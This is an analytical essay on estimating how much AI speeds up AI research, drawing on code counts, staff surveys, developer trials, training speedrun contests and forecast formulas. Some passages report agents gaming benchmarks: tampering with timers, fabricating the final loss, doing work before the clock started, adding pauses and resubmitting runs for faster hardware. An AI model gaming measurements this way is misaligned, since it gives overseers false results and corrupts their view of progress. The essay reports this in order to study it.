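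Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code when that rise began, and Kwa's impression is that newer models don't write much wordier code. If he is right, wordiness inflates all three figures but explains little of the growth between them. He adds that this could change, because researchers who no longer have time to read their code may let it get longer.

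Some of the additional code does something new but has little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a map of every dependency in a project, and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Such code still has some value, since people spend time producing it. If AI makes a task 25 times as fast and someone thinks it is worth an hour of their time, then each of the 25 hours of equivalent manual work is worth at least a twenty-fifth of an ordinary hour. In the simple formula, if half of Anthropic's additional code were worth a tenth as much as ordinary code, the 8 would fall to 4.85 and the uplift to 2.2.

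The calculation already includes part of this discount, because the formula values each additional line of code less than the one before. Kwa would subtract more only if researchers write more low-value code than is worth their time. They may well do so, since working with coding agents can be fun. But Anthropic doesn't reward staff for lines of code, so they have little direct reason to write extra lines.

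After weighing these problems, Kwa settled on a central estimate of 2.5. His METR colleague Nate Rush thought the discounts should be larger. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, researchers are producing only about 2.5 times as much real code. The simple formula then gives an uplift of 1.6. Neither had measurements from inside Anthropic that could settle the matter. One direct test would be to have a model delete every unnecessary line from samples of human and AI code, then compare how much remains.

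All of these estimates assume that AI helps only with coding. If it also makes the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as productive, the estimated uplift rises from 2.83 to 3.22. Time spent reviewing agents' work can lower the estimate. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their week to read everything their agents wrote. Anthropic's figure covers only merged code, so delays in review have already lowered it. But if review also takes a fifth of the time that researchers used to spend on thinking and experiments, the uplift falls from 2.83 to about 2.5.

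### From researcher uplift to research speed

With Redwood Research's exponents for labour and experiment compute, an uplift of 2.83 makes software progress 1.77 times as fast. Kwa calculates that doubling the speed of software progress would take an uplift of about 3.5.

Anthropic's public statements are about the overall pace of its AI progress, which includes gains from larger training runs. Its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, put the acceleration "well short of" a sustained doubling of that pace. An uplift of 2.83 makes overall progress only about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling it would take an uplift of 5.3 on the assumptions in Greenblatt's Redwood Research essay. An eightfold rise in code is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement, even if the new code is as good as the old.

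The system card's other claims are harder to reconcile. It also reported a productivity uplift of about 4 from the staff survey, which on Greenblatt's assumptions would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.75, not far short of 2. Yet Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would require an uplift roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. If the observed uplift was 4, the required uplift would be about 40, which under Greenblatt's formula would speed up progress by a factor of more than 5. For a 40-fold uplift to only double progress, the labour exponent would have to be about 0.25, slightly below the 0.3 to 0.7 that he considers plausible. Either Anthropic thinks research labour matters much less than outside forecasters do, or it didn't take its own survey literally.

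Company statements may understate the speedup even when staff surveys overstate it. In its August risk report, Anthropic described research as significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2x and called it plausible that the company had already passed 2x. METR read both versions and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration" (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

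### How people judge their own speedup

The figure of 4 comes from a March 2026 survey of 130 people from Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

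Greenblatt objected in the Redwood Research essay that the public couldn't tell what the 4 meant. It might mean that the staff's current work would take four times as long without AI. Or it might mean that Anthropic would be equally well off if its staff lost all AI help but worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Forecasters need the second measure, which is usually smaller because people take on more of the work that AI does well.

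In one of Anthropic's own examples, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of software errors in April 2026, and the engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years. Without AI, the company probably wouldn't have assigned anyone to it for that long, so Anthropic didn't gain four years of research, though the fixes may be very valuable.

A small amount of low-value work that AI greatly speeds up can dominate a person's estimate of their overall speedup. In METR's example, a researcher spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI doesn't speed up the rest of the week's work, all of it together would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without AI. The researcher could honestly report a speedup of nearly 4 times even if the website contributed almost nothing to the research.

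In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt guessed that AI had made research engineering 1.4 times as productive at the start of the year, and about 1.6 times as productive at OpenAI and Anthropic by April. He thought people might answer anything from 3 to 20 times if asked how much longer their current work would take without AI. He also lowered his estimate to account for code that is sloppier, less reliable and less well understood. After the Mythos announcement, he raised the engineering figure to 1.75 and put the uplift across all research work at 1.55. He describes his confidence in these guesses as low, but he thought well-informed Anthropic staff would also put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

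To compare speed with value, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly outside the large AI companies, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but across three versions of a question about value, the median respondent reported that their work had become only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The reported gain in value was therefore half to four fifths smaller than the reported gain in speed, and neither had been checked for accuracy.

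Even the value figures may be too high. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged their own speedup in the past. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed responded, so the sample may also overrepresent people with strong views about AI.

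Surveys can also mislead in a company's favour. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on an earlier staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR judged that the survey provided little evidence because of its framing, small sample and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

### What the trials measured

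Trials can measure speed without relying on people's impressions. Between February and June 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects and randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a 95 per cent interval from 2 to 39 per cent. But the developers believed AI had saved them about 20 per cent of their time.

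The slowdown no longer applies, because the tools were much weaker than today's and some of the developers had little practice with them. But the developers also overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points, and that error is still relevant. Staff who report a fourfold speedup believe that AI saves them 75 per cent of their time. If they were wrong by the same 40 points, the true saving would be 35 per cent and the speedup about 1.5-fold. Nobody knows whether the error is still that large, and people who use agents every day may have learned to judge them better.

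METR's survey suggests that people may also make this error when they recall past work. Respondents estimated, looking back, that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, midway through the period when the trial found a slowdown. But the survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both results could be correct.

METR began a follow-up trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in August 2025, and published the results in February 2026. Ten of the developers had taken part in the original trial, and their tasks now took 18 per cent less time with AI than without it, a speedup of about 1.2. For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4 per cent less time, a speedup of 1.04. The intervals around both estimates include no effect. They run from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the original group, and from 15 per cent less to 9 per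 cent more for the recruits.

The follow-up's estimate was biased downward because some developers and tasks were missing from it. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from working without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

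Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI saves 10 per cent of the time on six of them and 80 per cent on the other four. All ten take 62 hours with AI instead of 100, a speedup of 1.6. If the developer keeps those four out of the trial, METR would measure a speedup of only 1.1.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for signs of this bias in the tasks that developers did submit. The speedup was 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save substantial time. The highest estimate for any one developer was 25 per cent, which is probably too high because it is the largest of 57 noisy estimates. If the withheld tasks were like the most promising ones in the trial, adding them would not bring the result anywhere near a twofold speedup. They may have been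 different, though, because developers withheld them in the expectation of unusually large savings.

The follow-up therefore gives a weak lower limit on uplift in late 2025, before Anthropic had Mythos Preview. It can't show whether uplift at Anthropic in spring 2026 was 1.5 or 2.5.

### How much have forecasters already taken off?

The table converts the estimates for Anthropic in spring 2026 into research speed on Greenblatt's assumptions.

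| Estimate | Researcher uplift | Speedup of software progress | Speedup of AI progress as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff survey | 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Kwa, all code equal | 2.83 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Kwa, central estimate | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Kwa, uneven speedup | 2.33 to 2.66 | 1.6 to 1.7 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| Kwa, uneven speedup and wordier code | 1.84 to 2.08 | 1.4 to 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Rush's objection | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
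| Greenblatt | 1.55 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Forecasters had already discounted the staff survey heavily. The survey implies a multiplier of 4, a gain of 3 above the no-AI level of 1. Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55 is equivalent to 18 per cent of that gain, the 2 that Kokotajlo chose for the AI Futures Model to a third, and the 2.5 that Kwa derived from the code count to half. Halving the surveyed gain gives 2.5, which is only as low as the highest of these estimates. To argue that the forecasters are too optimistic, a sceptic has to justify a further cut to their own figures.

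Most of the drop from eight times the code to a research speedup of 1.8 or less occurs because research also depends on thinking time and scarce chips. The uneven speedup also contributes to the drop, because the low-stakes code works but matters less to research.

Wordier code is closer to Goodhart friction, because it raises the code count without advancing the research. Correcting for it lowers the estimated speedup of software progress from between 1.6 and 1.7 to between 1.4 and 1.5. That cuts the multiplier by only about 12 per cent, but it cuts the gain above 1 by nearly a third. Rush's assumptions, which also exclude code of very little value, reduce the gain from 0.77 to 0.29, or by more than 60 per cent. It is debatable whether all of that reduction counts as friction, because a barely useful tool isn't a false result. The deduction applies only to forecasts that start from the code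 count. Greenblatt was estimating the value of AI help when he arrived at 1.55, so he had already excluded padding and trivial work.

Neither calculation covers research results that turn out to be false. Code can be short, useful and correct and still implement an idea that fails at scale. A forecaster who starts from the code count would have to subtract any extra failures of this kind separately.

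Later figures show how hard it is to separate inflated reports from ordinary dilution. Brinsa reports that in informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The AI Futures Project estimated that AI sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 in the same period. If the labour exponent is 0.55, that corresponds to a researcher uplift of about 3.7, and staff would have overstated their speedup threefold. The uplift rises to about 11 with an exponent of 0.3, the bottom of Greenblatt's range, and staff would have been nearly right.

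## Does actual progress show the speedup?

If AI speeds up research, the things that research produces should improve faster. Measuring those improvements avoids much of the guesswork in staff surveys and code counts, because a false finding or a pointless script doesn't make a model train faster. Still, if progress is slower than reports of AI help suggest, the agents' gains may be false, or AI may have helped less than people thought. Fast progress may come from growth in computing power rather than from AI.

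The NanoGPT speedrun removes part of this ambiguity because every entry has to reach the same loss, 3.28 on unseen web text, using eight H100 chips. A bigger machine therefore can't explain a new record, though contestants can still use extra chips to search for improvements.

### Who made the speedrun faster?

Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. In April 2026, METR sorted the records by how deep each idea was and where it came from, with help from Claude Code. Shallow and moderate changes, such as adjusting a setting or adapting a known method, sped up training about 21-fold. Deeper ideas account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. Only one of the first 20 records used an idea invented for the contest, compared with a third of the later ones.

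The seconds an idea saves are a poor measure of how useful it is elsewhere. One contestant invented Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training, and the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used it in models thousands of times as large as the contest's. A setting tuned to the contest's small model might save as many seconds but be useless in any other model.

Four of the 77 records are credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. *Aster* (2026) lists the gains from three of them as 0.9, 1.3 and 1.6 per cent. Together these three shortened the run by less than 4 per cent, while the contest as a whole has shortened it by 57 per cent since early 2025. METR rated all four agent records shallow or moderate, but many recent human records were no deeper. One of the agents noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. Nobody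 has published how many failed attempts preceded the four records, or how much the human partners steered the agents.

### What does a 1 per cent gain cost?

In July 2026 METR estimated the labour cost of these improvements. Two prolific contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together saved 9.8 per cent, or about 14 hours for each 1 per cent. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from its code, then scaled up the estimates because the model had underestimated the hours for those six records. This gave about 16 hours for each 1 per cent, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Uncertainty in the scaling alone gives a range of about $1,600 to $3,900. The true cost may be higher still, because METR left out another 500 hours or so that one contributor had spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas.

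METR found that this price stayed roughly constant as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. This is weak evidence that β, the parameter for how quickly software gains get harder, is near zero. Kwa's forecasting model puts β between 0.3 and 1, and a value near zero would bring its forecast dates forward. But a β of 0.3 would have raised the price by only 23 per cent as the record halved, and estimates this rough could easily miss such a rise. METR itself doubts that the price would stay constant for much longer.

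METR then had six AI models try to improve the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 chips, five days and a budget of up to $10,000, including the chips. METR re-ran the results to remove luck and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had improved the record by about 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 by about 1 per cent. People would have improved it by about 4 per cent for $10,000.

Friction explains some of that shortfall. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth roughly 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's, which leaves speedups of 0.9 and 0.5 per cent. But Opus 4.8's figure had already fallen from 4 per cent to 1.5 per cent before the maintainer rejected anything. Opus 4.8 wasted some of its budget pursuing apparent gains that were only noise, but the main problem was that the agents found too few improvements. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, mostly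 different combinations of the same few settings.

METR uses the term "expenditure horizon" for the budget at which an agent and people would achieve equal gains. The agent is better value than people only below that budget. Opus 4.8's horizon was $3,300 and GPT-5.5's was $2,300. People would have gained 1.3 per cent with $3,300, so Opus 4.8 must have gained that much by then, and the last two thirds of its budget added only about 0.2 percentage points. The horizon depends heavily on how much people are assumed to cost. Opus 4.8's rises from $120 to $14,400 as the assumed cost of a 1 per cent gain by people rises from $1,000 to $10,000.

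This comparison leaves out people working with agents, who may do better than either alone. In November 2026 METR piloted a way to test this. It randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them all eight hours to make the same training script run faster.

### Gaming the stopwatch

Agents can game an output measure too. In early versions of METR's test, they tried to control the timer, report their own times, submit an already trained model, and fabricate the final loss. METR moved the timer and the scoring into files the agents couldn't edit.

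Fulcrum's *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest, to train an image classifier to 94 per cent accuracy on one chip in the least time. Fable 5's measured time beat the record by 22.0 per cent, but it had done some of the work before the clock started and had added a 60-second pause to let the chip cool down. Fulcrum removed the parts it judged to be gaming, ran the best program 200 times, and found an improvement of 7.6 per cent. In other runs, Fable resubmitted near-identical programs to try to get a faster machine.

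About two thirds of the measured gain therefore disappeared. The rest came from training on shrunken images first, a technique well known elsewhere but not used in any of this contest's published records. A forecaster would need to apply a very large discount for friction to the clock reading, but none to the audited time.

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't beat the record, so Fulcrum started them from an older program, and both appeared to improve that program by about 23 per cent. Most of the gain came from shortening the training schedule. Fulcrum had lengthened the schedule beforehand so that the starting program would reliably reach 94 per cent, and the agents mostly undid that change. The 23 per cent is therefore weak evidence of research progress, even though neither model needed to cheat to get it.

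### Do the agents already know the answers?

Agents can also do well by reproducing human work they have memorised. METR first started its agents from a five-minute record set in November 2024. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one that a person had introduced two records later. GPT-5.5 made changes very similar to later records without mentioning them. METR didn't count these runs as evidence and started agents from the March 2026 record instead, because none of the models showed any knowledge of what came after it. Fulcrum also found that Fable 5 had memorised the entire record-holding program.

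If an agent remembers a published improvement, the old program still runs faster, so re-running it won't reveal that the agent remembered the answer. But a frontier lab has no published answer for its agents to remember, so the gain would not recur there. Older models struggled even when the answers were public. According to *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), agents asked to reproduce individual records without hints recovered at most a fifth of the human speedup.

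### Why the agent results conflict

In May 2026, agents briefly beat people on another track of the speedrun. This track counts training steps instead of seconds and lets contestants change little besides the optimiser and its settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ran about 10,000 experiments in two weeks. Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with the human record of 2,990.

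People had supplied many of the ideas. The agents could read other contestants' public submissions. After Prime Intellect's staff restarted Opus 4.7, it found a method in one of these submissions and built its record on that method. The staff intervened about 100 times in all. When they required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

A much weaker result came out the same month. *NanoGPT-Bench*, from the company Intology, measured the share of five months of human progress on the speedrun that agents could recover by themselves. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the leader with 9.3 per cent. The agents used most of their computing power to adjust settings. They sometimes reasoned about new algorithms but tended to avoid building them.

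In August, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported results for 18 models on the step-counting track, this time without internet access. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps. The best human claim had by then fallen to 2,600, a gap of 690 steps. The table shows how much of that gap some of the models closed.

| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by best run | Length of best run |
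|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

Gaming probably doesn't explain the high scores. A locked program accepted a claim only if eight training runs on fixed random seeds averaged below the target by a margin that allowed for luck. A separate AI monitor produced hundreds of reports and found no cheating. Luck played some part, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising. Two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps after a day, about as much as GPT-5.5's entire gain.

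The 9 and 82 per cent figures are less contradictory than they look. NanoGPT-Bench tested older models for about 2.7 days, on a track where people had also gained from better chip code and changes to the model being trained. In Prime Intellect's test, GPT-5.5, already available in May, closed only 8 per cent of the gap. Fable 5 did far better, partly because it was a stronger model and ran for more than a week.

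How much a model speeds up training depends as much on the starting point as on the model. Opus 4.8 saved 8.3 per cent of the training steps in Prime Intellect's test but only 1.5 per cent of the training time in METR's. Steps and time aren't directly comparable, but the starting points also differed. METR gave it a program that dozens of people and several agents had already improved, while Prime Intellect gave it a tuned baseline that lacked many known optimiser improvements.

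Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run. Almost all the models found the same winning ideas, but they differed in how they tested them. Weaker models abandoned a whole family of ideas after one run, or took their own coding errors as proof that an idea was bad. Stronger models repeated experiments with borderline results and retried failed ideas after the program had changed. Skill and careful checking improved together here, which is evidence against the worry that friction must grow as agents become more skilled. But this task had a fast, trustworthy test, and the two may not improve together where tests are slow.

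### Low-hanging fruit

A real gain can still mislead a forecaster about what comes next. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them. An agent picks faster for the money but can reach only the low ones, a share λ of the total. After spending x_H on people and x_A on agents, the share of apples left on the tree is

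λ × e^(−r_H × x_H − r_A × x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H × x_H).

Here r_H and r_A are the rates at which a dollar spent on people and agents, respectively, finds the apples within their reach. The first term is for the low apples, which both people and agents can pick, and the second is for the high apples, which only people can pick. The laboratory can't shrink the second term by spending more on agents.

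Opus 4.8's results in METR's test roughly fit this model if the improvements it could find were worth a total of 1.5 per cent of the training time. In that case, the first dollars spent on the agent save 2.4 times as much training time as the same money spent on people. After $3,300, another dollar spent on it saves less than a third as much as a dollar spent on people. The laboratory should switch back to people after spending about $1,400, when the agent has cut training time by 0.9 per cent. The same gain would have cost about $2,200 with people, so the agent saves the laboratory about $800. Running the agent again would add almost nothing.

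A forecaster who saw only the first few hundred dollars of spending in that run might enter a lasting multiplier of 2.4 into a model, when the agent had provided a single small step forward. None of this difference comes from friction, because every improvement the agent found is real. In most forecasting models, better AI permanently raises the rate of progress, but in Cunningham and Shetty's, each new agent moves the frontier forward once and then human research continues at its old pace.

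The agents' records also show diminishing returns. Fable 5 saved 280 steps in its first day and another 284 over the following week or so. People's gains diminish too, and the only evidence here that theirs diminish more slowly is the stable price METR found for human progress.

Lasting acceleration is still possible in this model. Each new generation of agents can find improvements that earlier ones couldn't, and human discoveries may bring more within the agents' reach. If generations arrive quickly, the separate jumps will look like steady progress. Cunningham and Shetty calculate that the process could sustain itself if doubling an agent's time horizon let it find enough improvements to more than double the next generation's. The rise from 8 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 82 per cent for Fable 5 suggests that agents' reach was growing fast in 2026. The model also leaves out the help that AI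 gives to human researchers, which is most of what coding and researcher uplift measure.

### Are discoveries coming faster?

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, looks for changes of pace across many public records of discovery, with January 2026 as the likely turning point. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that errors probably remain.

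| Public record | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws disclosed in cURL | 9 | 36 by late June |
| Security flaws disclosed in OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by early August |
| Security flaws disclosed in Firefox | 210 | 342 by early August |
| New combinatorics preprints | 368 a month | 743 in July |
| Rating gain of the chess program Stockfish | About 50 points a year on average since 2013 | No sign of acceleration |

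Discoveries of security flaws rose sharply, but the count overstates the gain. In cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI or AI security firms were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The number of flaws that attackers have exploited is rising much more slowly, though exploitation can come months or years after disclosure. Better AI also doesn't explain all of the rise, because companies have spent heavily on looking for flaws. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million of model use for finding and fixing them.

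METR found that progress in mathematics had probably sped up, but it found no good way to measure the speedup. The number of preprints is a poor measure of their value. When METR was writing, AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists in 2026, and later proofs have since raised that number.

None of seven histories of optimisation progress, including those of the NanoGPT speedrun, the image-classifier contest, Stockfish and a commercial solver for planning problems, showed a clear acceleration. The speedrun already had five records credited to AI agents. Its pace picked up in September 2025. Unreported AI use could be one reason, so the progress credited to humans may include some help from AI.

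Metric gaming and checking costs are a poor explanation for these flat records. Anyone can time a training run or have two chess programs play each other thousands of times, so checking takes little effort and false gains rarely enter the record. More likely, agents couldn't find many improvements, or few people paid to have them try. The flat records puzzled METR, because researchers had reported in January that a simple system had improved on the best known result for every optimisation problem they tried.

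The records are also too noisy to rule out the modest speedups that forecasters assume. If AI had made Stockfish's progress 1.3 times as fast from January 2026, the program would have gained about 9 extra rating points by mid-August. A jump to three or four times the old pace would be much easier to detect.

The AI companies' own discoveries could be accelerating without the public seeing it, and METR thinks this quite plausible. But the few published cases suggest that large gains in one part of model development can produce smaller gains overall. For example, Google's AlphaEvolve made one important piece of Gemini's chip code 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

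### Are the models themselves improving faster?

Finished models include whatever the companies discovered and kept private. Their scores also exclude most false research gains, provided the companies haven't tuned the models to the tests. But the scores also reflect growth in computing power. With Redwood Research's exponents, doubling experiment compute makes software progress 1.37 times as fast. Making every researcher 1.77 times as productive has the same effect, and so does an apparent researcher uplift of 2.5 if half the gain is false. A forecaster couldn't tell from the resulting models' scores which of the three had happened.

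Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early results and checked how well each predicted the following months. The best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models and earlier ones, with a jump between them. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't settle whether progress will keep speeding up.

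The break came with the first reasoning models in 2024, at about the same time that companies began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer. Automated research is unlikely to have caused the break, because AI tools were still slowing experienced developers down in METR's trial in early 2025. The acceleration may also be limited to work that is easy to check.

Some of the faster pace may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* reports that models' time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable fraction of compute spending and can no longer expand so quickly.

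### How close has reality been to *AI 2027*?

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario and judged that reality was moving at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted pace. The figure combines predictions on subjects such as AI capabilities, security at AI companies and public concern about AI, so it depends on which predictions the forecasters include and how they combine them. They dropped some older predictions, and they left out one about the largest Chinese company's computing power because they had too little data.

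The prediction about the speedup of AI research, the most relevant one here, was much further behind schedule than the others, partly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of the speedup at the scenario's starting point. The overall figure therefore gives little support to the large multipliers in *AI 2027*, most of which apply only after the scenario's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

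The missing 10 to 30 per cent doesn't measure friction either, because slower growth in computing power, less useful AI or over-optimism about adoption would produce the same shortfall. Faster growth in one area could also hide a loss in another. Kokotajlo nevertheless used the comparison to check his forecast. He calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60 per cent.

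## How many months does a given discount add?

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's simplest forecast put the Automated Coder 21 months away. Its formula can also convert a discount on the speedup into a delay. The delays below are illustrations calculated from the forecasters' equations and parameters, not results the forecasters published.

In that AI Futures Project forecast, coding uplift starts at 2 and has to reach 20. The gain, which here means uplift minus 1, doubles every 5 months.

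### A lower starting point

If a share d of the present gain is unreal, only 1 − d of it is left, and the growing gain needs extra doublings to make up the difference. With a doubling time D, the delay from a level discount is

D × log₂(1 / (1 − d)).

Losing half the gain delays a milestone by one doubling, or 5 months. Losing three quarters delays it by two doublings, or 10 months. The formula doesn't include the required uplift, so every later milestone on the same curve is delayed by the same number of months.

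| Coding uplift now | Where the figure comes from | Months until uplift reaches 20 | Difference from Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | 13 | 8 months earlier |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 | None |
| 1.5 | Half of Kokotajlo's gain | 26 | 5 months later |
| 1.2 | Upper estimate from METR's late-2025 trial | 33 | 12 months later |
| 1.04 | Lower estimate from the same trial | 44 | 23 months later |

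Kokotajlo had already added 8 months to his forecast by using a speedup of 2 instead of the survey's 4. The last row lowers the speedup to 1.04, which removes 96 per cent of his remaining gain but still adds less than two years. METR thought 1.04 was too low.

The same formula can convert the disputes about Anthropic's code count into months. A forecaster who treated the eightfold rise in code as an eightfold coding uplift would expect the Automated Coder in 7 months. Kwa's correction for wordier code lowers the uplift to about 4.4, which adds 5 months. Rush's larger correction lowers it to 2.5, which adds 11 months. Both corrected figures are still above Kokotajlo's figure of 2, so neither is a reason to lengthen his forecast.

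False research results would be a separate deduction. For an agent with PostTrainBench's hacking rate and a good monitor, an estimated 4 per cent of adopted gains would come from gamed results that reviewers missed, which would add a delay of about nine days. The corresponding share for BaitBench is 26 per cent, which would add about 2 months. Even the full BaitBench rate of 57 per cent, with no checking, would add 6 months.

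These delays are short because Kokotajlo expects the gain to double quickly. The same discount adds a longer delay to a forecast that assumes slower growth. In the Redwood Research essay, for example, Greenblatt put researcher uplift at 1.55 and the Automated Coder four years away, but said he would expect it in 1.3 years if uplift were really 4. If we use his uplift figures in the formula with a target of 20, his four-year forecast implies a doubling time of about 9.4 months. Halving the gain would therefore delay his forecast by over 9 months, compared with 5 months for Kokotajlo's.

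Greenblatt's two dates, which are 32 months apart, also provide a rough check on the formula. At a doubling time of 9.4 months, raising the starting uplift from 1.55 to 4 accounts for 23 of those months. The other 9 come from faster growth, because the earlier date implies a doubling time of about 6 months. This fits his view that the higher starting point would account for most of the change.

Errors in measuring the speedup can matter as much as friction. METR's central estimate was that progress at Anthropic had doubled in pace, but according to Lifland and colleagues, METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration, Greenblatt's exponents convert that range into a researcher uplift of 1.7 to 7.9. If coding uplift equals researcher uplift, an uplift of 20 is between 7 and 24 months away. That spread is wider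 than the delay from discarding four fifths of Kokotajlo's gain.

The required uplift is uncertain too. The full AI Futures Model gives a median of 32 for it, which the forecasters think is somewhat too high because AI can also do coding tasks less efficiently than people. Using 32 instead of 20 adds 3.5 months, the same as a 39 per cent level discount.

### Slower growth

A growth-rate discount acts on every doubling that remains. If friction reduces the growth rate by a share g, the doubling time becomes D / (1 − g). A forecast that was T months away slips by

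T × g / (1 − g).

Reducing the growth rate by a third lengthens the doubling time from 5 months to 7.5 and adds 11 months to Kokotajlo's 21. Halving the growth rate lengthens the doubling time to 10 months and adds 21 months. With either reduction, a milestone twice as far away slips by twice as much, whereas a discount to the level delays near and distant milestones by the same number of months.

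Together, the two discounts add a longer delay than the sum of their separate delays. If half the present gain is unreal and the doubling time is really 7.5 months, the Automated Coder is 39 months away, a delay of 18 months. Separately, the discounts would add 5 and 11 months. The combined delay is longer because the lost doubling takes 7.5 months to make up instead of 5.

The full delay occurs only if growth stays slow. In the earlier example, the unreal share of the agents' contribution rises from 10 to 40 per cent over a year. If it then stops rising, the delay is only 3 months. If the real share instead keeps shrinking at the same pace, the delay is about 7 months, and nearly two thirds of the agents' apparent contribution is unreal by the time the Automated Coder arrives.

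A reliability bottleneck could have a larger effect. In the earlier example based on Halstead's concern, reliability becomes the limit after 10 months, when uplift is 5, and the doubling time rises to 10 months. The gain then takes another 22 months to grow from 4 to 19, so the Automated Coder arrives after 32 months instead of 21.

In the full model, by contrast, the doubling time gets shorter as AI approaches full automation of coding, because the model lets AI eventually do every coding task. A reader of the AI Futures Project's August update quoted the model website's results for Kokotajlo's settings. When the model used uplift as its evidence, the median date for the Automated Coder was October 2027, about seven months earlier than the simple formula gives. The 80 per cent range ran from November 2026 to May 2031, or 54 months. Even halving the growth rate in the simple formula adds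 a delay less than half as long as that range.

### A cap on the speedup

Checking can also put a ceiling on uplift. Suppose a share v of the original work is checking that AI can't speed up, and AI does everything else s times as fast. Uplift is then

1 / (v + (1 − v) / s).

As s grows, uplift approaches 1/v, so an uplift of 20 requires v to be below 5 per cent.

A ceiling above 20 still delays the milestone, because the rest of the work has to go much faster to make up for the time spent checking. The table assumes uplift is 2 now and that the gain on the rest of the work doubles every 5 months.

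| Work that is fixed checking | Highest possible uplift | Delay in reaching 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 3 months |
| 3% | 33 | 6 months |
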